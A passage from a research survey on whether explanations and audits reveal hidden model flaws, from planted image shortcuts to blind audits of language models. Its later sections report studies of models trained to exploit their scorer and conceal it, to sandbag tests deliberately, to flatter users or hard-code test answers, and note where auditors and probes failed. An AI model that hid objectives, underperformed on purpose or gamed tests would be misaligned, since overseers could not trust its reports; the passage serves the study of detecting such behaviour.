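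Other recent studies measure people's preferences or how faithful explanations are to the model, rather than whether people judge a model correctly. In *Diffexplainer* (2024), 100 computer science students preferred global explanations made of generated images to an older kind of picture, but people can prefer an explanation without learning more from it. *Incremental XAI* (2024) compared explanations of house-price predictions and found the global ones least faithful to the model and the local ones most faithful. Most of the 14 people interviewed preferred explanations that varied by house over one fixed set of factors.

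None of these experiments had one group choose between models using a representative set of explanations and another group choose using a model-wide summary. Such a comparison would need many pairs of models, including some where the model with higher held-out accuracy is also better in use. In the newsgroup experiment, people could pick the right model by always choosing the one with the more sensible-looking words. That rule would fail whenever the better model relied on a sound cue that looked strange.

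## Do explanations reveal a flaw nobody told the user to look for?

A developer checking a new model usually doesn't know whether it has a flaw or what the flaw would look like. Researchers can imitate this by planting a flaw without telling users.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in classifiers for three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and recognising dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class by adding a small text tag or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, a hospital tag reading "MGH" marked the images of children who had not reached puberty.

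A model may not use a planted cue, so Adebayo and colleagues calculated a "spurious score" for each model. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the cue, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. If 200 X-rays meet these conditions and adding the tag makes the model classify 180 of them as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They counted a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

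They then made heat maps with four gradient-based methods and compared them using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three main comparisons:

- For a known flaw, they compared the flawed model's map of a tagged image with a map that highlights only the tag. A high value means that someone looking for the tag would find it.
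- For an unknown flaw, they compared the flawed and sound models' maps of an untagged image. A high value means that the map would not alert anyone.
- For false alarms, they compared the sound and flawed models' maps of a tagged image. A high value means that a sound model would look flawed.

The table shows the results for the tag in hand X-rays. Its last column compares the sound model's map of a tagged image with a map that highlights only the tag.

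| Method | Known flaw | Unknown flaw | False alarm | Sound model's map compared with the tag alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the model relied on it. But they also highlighted it when the model didn't rely on it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a flaw. For dog breeds, the plain gradient maps matched the tag more closely for sound models (0.76) than for flawed ones (0.71). The spurious score distinguishes sound models from flawed ones much more clearly.

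Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown flaw. Their figures support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps of untagged images were very similar for flawed and sound models. For the other three methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule, so those maps did differ. The similarity index doesn't show whether a person would notice the difference or connect it with a flaw. Two sound models trained from different random seeds would also produce somewhat different maps.

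The blur was hard to find even for someone looking for it. In the hand X-rays, the flawed models' maps matched the blurred background with a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21.

The researchers also tried TCAV, which measures a model's response to a concept that the user supplies. It revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied those as concepts, but not the blur. When they supplied only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the finger joints and the wrist, its scores for flawed and sound models did not differ significantly. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

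Another method ranks training images by their influence, meaning how much the model's error on a test image would change if developers retrained the model without that training image. For a test image with the planted cue, a flawed model's most influential training images more often had the cue too. The method worked for all three cues, but the user has to choose a test image that contains the cue and notice what the training images have in common. A common quality check, which measures how many of the most influential images share the test image's class, was misleading because flawed models scored better on it.

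### The study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups and warned only one about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

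| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When users weren't warned about the flaw, every kind of explanation lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop in each case. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the explanations made people less enthusiastic about the model but didn't lead them to reject it.

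Some of this was general caution, since the influential training images also lowered the sound model's rating to 3. They therefore did not help people tell the two models apart. SmoothGrad and TCAV did somewhat better than the paper's conclusion suggests, because people without a warning rated the sound model one point above the flawed one.

Only the warned TCAV users rejected the flawed model, giving it a median rating of 2. But they gave the sound model only a 3, so the gap was still one point. The warning may have made them stricter towards both models without helping them tell the two apart, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure. People who got a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model above the sound one, so a one-point gap can arise without any insight into the flaw.

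### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) by asking whether explanations contain any information about an unknown flaw, even if people can't use it. They replaced the human user with a second classifier, which receives one explanation and decides whether it came from a flawed or a sound model. The second classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

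The idea comes from information theory. If flawed and sound models are equally common, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

1 − *D*,

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of flawed models and those of sound models. *D* is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap. Trained classifiers seldom reach this limit in practice, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

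The researchers used two collections of computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional, and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise as a cue. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models. They then trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each.

| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
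|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 80% | 83% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Influential training images | 89% | 88% | 80% | 68% | 87% | 70% |
| Extracted concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% | 60% | 72% | 57% |

All three kinds of explanation contained usable information. For the 3D shapes, the second classifier was at least 98% accurate even with heat maps of cue-free images from other classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would reveal the flaw to a person.

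A classifier can detect flawed models from a numerical difference too small to help a person. Suppose the background of a heat map has an average brightness of 0.50 for sound models and 0.52 for flawed ones, with little variation within each group. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both can put a threshold at 0.51 and be right nearly every time. Someone looking at a single map can't see the difference, and wouldn't know that 0.52 was suspicious even after measuring it.

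Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier similarity measures. They built ideal heat maps for a planted stripe, then replaced them with pure noise. The unknown-flaw measure barely changed, from 0.991 for the ideal maps to 0.996 for the noise, while the second classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to 51%.

The second classifier had not seen the 60 test models before, but it had learned from 70 others with exactly the same planted flaw. A developer who could supply such examples would already know what to look for. The result shows that information about the flaw exists, at least for simple shapes, but not that anyone can extract such information about a flaw they have never seen. The result is therefore compatible with the study of 200 people.

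### Words that look wrong but are good evidence

People can also notice a cue and misjudge it. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) examines cues that seem to contradict common sense but still work on test data. For instance, "problems" can indicate a positive review because satisfied customers write "no problems". A user who sees only the highlighted word may think the model is mistaken or invent a wrong reason for the cue.

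Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, studied a classifier that separates genuine from fake reviews of Chicago hotels. It had an F1 of 0.88 and associated the word "Chicago" with fake reviews. The researchers gave language models 30 such predictive words and asked what writing patterns might explain them. One suggestion was that fake reviews name-drop places and brands. Another was that they mention husbands and vacations to make a story plausible.

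In a laboratory study, eight people judged hotel reviews with the classifier's predictions. In one phase they saw only the highlighted words, and in the other each word came with a description of the pattern. All eight found the words alone confusing. They ignored them or made up their own reasons, which differed from person to person and often had no basis in the model. With the descriptions, they began to reason about patterns of writing, and most accepted some and rejected others.

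Eight interviews can't establish that people make better decisions this way. Qu and colleagues summarise stronger evidence from an online experiment with 220 people. Participants who had seen the patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without the classifier's help than those who had seen only the words.

The descriptions may still be wrong about why a word is predictive. Qu and colleagues suggest that fake reviewers write "Chicago" because they repeat the hotel's full name to promote the brand. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) suggests instead that people who only imagine a stay mention the city because they can't name specific places. Both explanations are plausible, and they could both be true.

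Qu and colleagues tested whether the patterns hold elsewhere by training classifiers on the Chicago reviews and applying them to reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Accuracy was 74% with single words, 72% with the patterns and 78% with both, so the patterns added useful information outside Chicago. City names also predicted fake reviews in the other three cities. But paid online workers wrote the fake reviews and verified travellers wrote the genuine ones. The patterns may therefore partly describe how those workers write, much as the classifiers in Verma's corpus learned the house styles of publishers.

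### What a user needs in order to find a flaw

An explanation exposes a shortcut only if the user can see the cue the model relies on, looks at examples that contain it, and knows that it is a bad reason for the prediction.

To reveal a visible cue, an explanation must also be able to represent it. Adebayo and colleagues tried the automatic segmentation used by ACE, a method that finds concepts by dividing images into parts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. A user who relied on those parts would usually not have seen the tag as a separate concept.

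The user must also choose the right output to explain. Adebayo and colleagues advise users of heat maps to explain the class that the cue favours. A developer who suspects the MGH tag should therefore take X-rays with the tag and make heat maps for "pre-puberty". A heat map for "late puberty" might not highlight the tag, even though the model relies on it. This advice helps someone test a suspicion, but someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to pick that combination of image and class.

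Recognising a bad reason takes knowledge of the subject. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that people's beliefs about which features matter can help them use explanations to detect a model's errors. A radiologist knows where to look on an X-ray, and would question a model that relied on a corner of the image. The same kind of judgement would lead most people to reject "Chicago", so a cue that looks wrong should be tested before anyone removes it.

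### Blind audits of language models

Unexpected flaws are harder to find in language models because the models can do so many different things. Auditors can't check every kind of conversation, and a flaw may appear in only a few. Researchers test auditing methods by training a model to have a hidden behaviour, then asking people to find it without telling them what it is.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the best-known example. The researchers trained a model to exploit faults in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that objective. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams did not have to distinguish the model from sound ones, so their success doesn't show how often they would have raised a false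 alarm.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models, and the results were much worse. A team at AISI trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability by deliberately doing badly on certain tests. The team gave the sound models harmless oddities to make them look suspicious. Another team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations.

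The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three sound models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance and exposed the one the auditors had missed. But it sometimes improved sound models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Five models and one auditing team are too few to give a reliable error rate. The other team was also trying to mislead the auditors.

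### Which auditing tools help

Audits by people are slow, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor to compare tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations, and additional training had made it less likely to disclose that behaviour. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, with no penalty for wrong ones.

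Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied inputs. Success rose to 58.0% when the audited model continued raw text, to 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and to 51.6% when it continued an answer that someone else had begun. These techniques gave no improvement when the auditor had to write the inputs itself.

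Tools that read or change a model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 points.

Finding the right example made a large difference for one behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found this through conversation because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the tool made the model write the user's messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked there. The auditor followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

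In other cases the auditor had the evidence but did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers. A dictionary of learned features gave a good clue, showing activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests. But the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap", and it resembles the gap between what a heat map shows and what a person notices.

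### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied surprising behaviour that arose without special training. In one example, the language model Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Misleading names in the code caused most of these errors, since the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the researchers changed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

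The researchers collected many such edits, including plausible ones that had made little difference, and asked an AI predictor which edits would change the model's behaviour. In some cases the predictor saw only the conversation, and in others it could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations, including a feature dictionary. None of the tools improved its predictions, although similar tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours.

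Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason. Narrow training often leaves a concept active that is unrelated to the conversation, and an auditor can look for these anomalies. A natural mistake usually has its cause in the conversation itself, so the tools' output includes the misleading names and the wrong answer without connecting them. The causal link was explicit in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

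This experiment tested whether the tools help someone judge a suggested cause. The tools might still help someone think of one, though Karvonen and colleagues doubt this too. They found that in four published cases where researchers had used such a tool to explain strange behaviour, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

### Finding the flaw in a list of problems

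*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports much higher detection rates for models that predict how stroke patients will recover. Liu and Yang trained eight ordinary models on patient records and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The flaws were large. For example, if the original model gave a patient in an underestimated subgroup a 50% risk, the flawed copy would give 27%.

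GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could choose any inputs and see the model's predictions, but had no access to the model's internals. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. It missed only the smallest reversal, in all three runs on that model. Choosing inputs made the flaws easier to find, because the auditor could construct patients whose predictions reveal them. Many of the flaws also contradicted medical knowledge the auditor already had.

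The instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for, so the auditor had more guidance than the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues did not warn. Liu and Yang also wrote a script to search for the same three kinds, and it found all 24 flaws. Neither result shows how well an auditor would detect a kind of flaw that nobody had mentioned.

The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the models without a planted flaw. Of all the reported problems Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their test. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass, and 15% of the checkable reports described something they could not find.

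The value of such an audit depends on how common serious flaws are. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw like the planted ones. Among 1,000 models, the auditor would list problems for nearly all of the 100 flawed models and about 788 of the 900 others, so only about 11% of the models with listed problems would have such a flaw. Liu and Yang's check reduces false alarms. The first problem on the list passed it in only six of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, but in at least 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models. If a hospital flagged only models whose first listed problem passed, about 30% of them would have such a flaw. Some of the other flagged models might have real faults from ordinary training, because a problem passes only if the model behaves that way. The check doesn't require patients' outcomes, so the hospital could run it before using the model.
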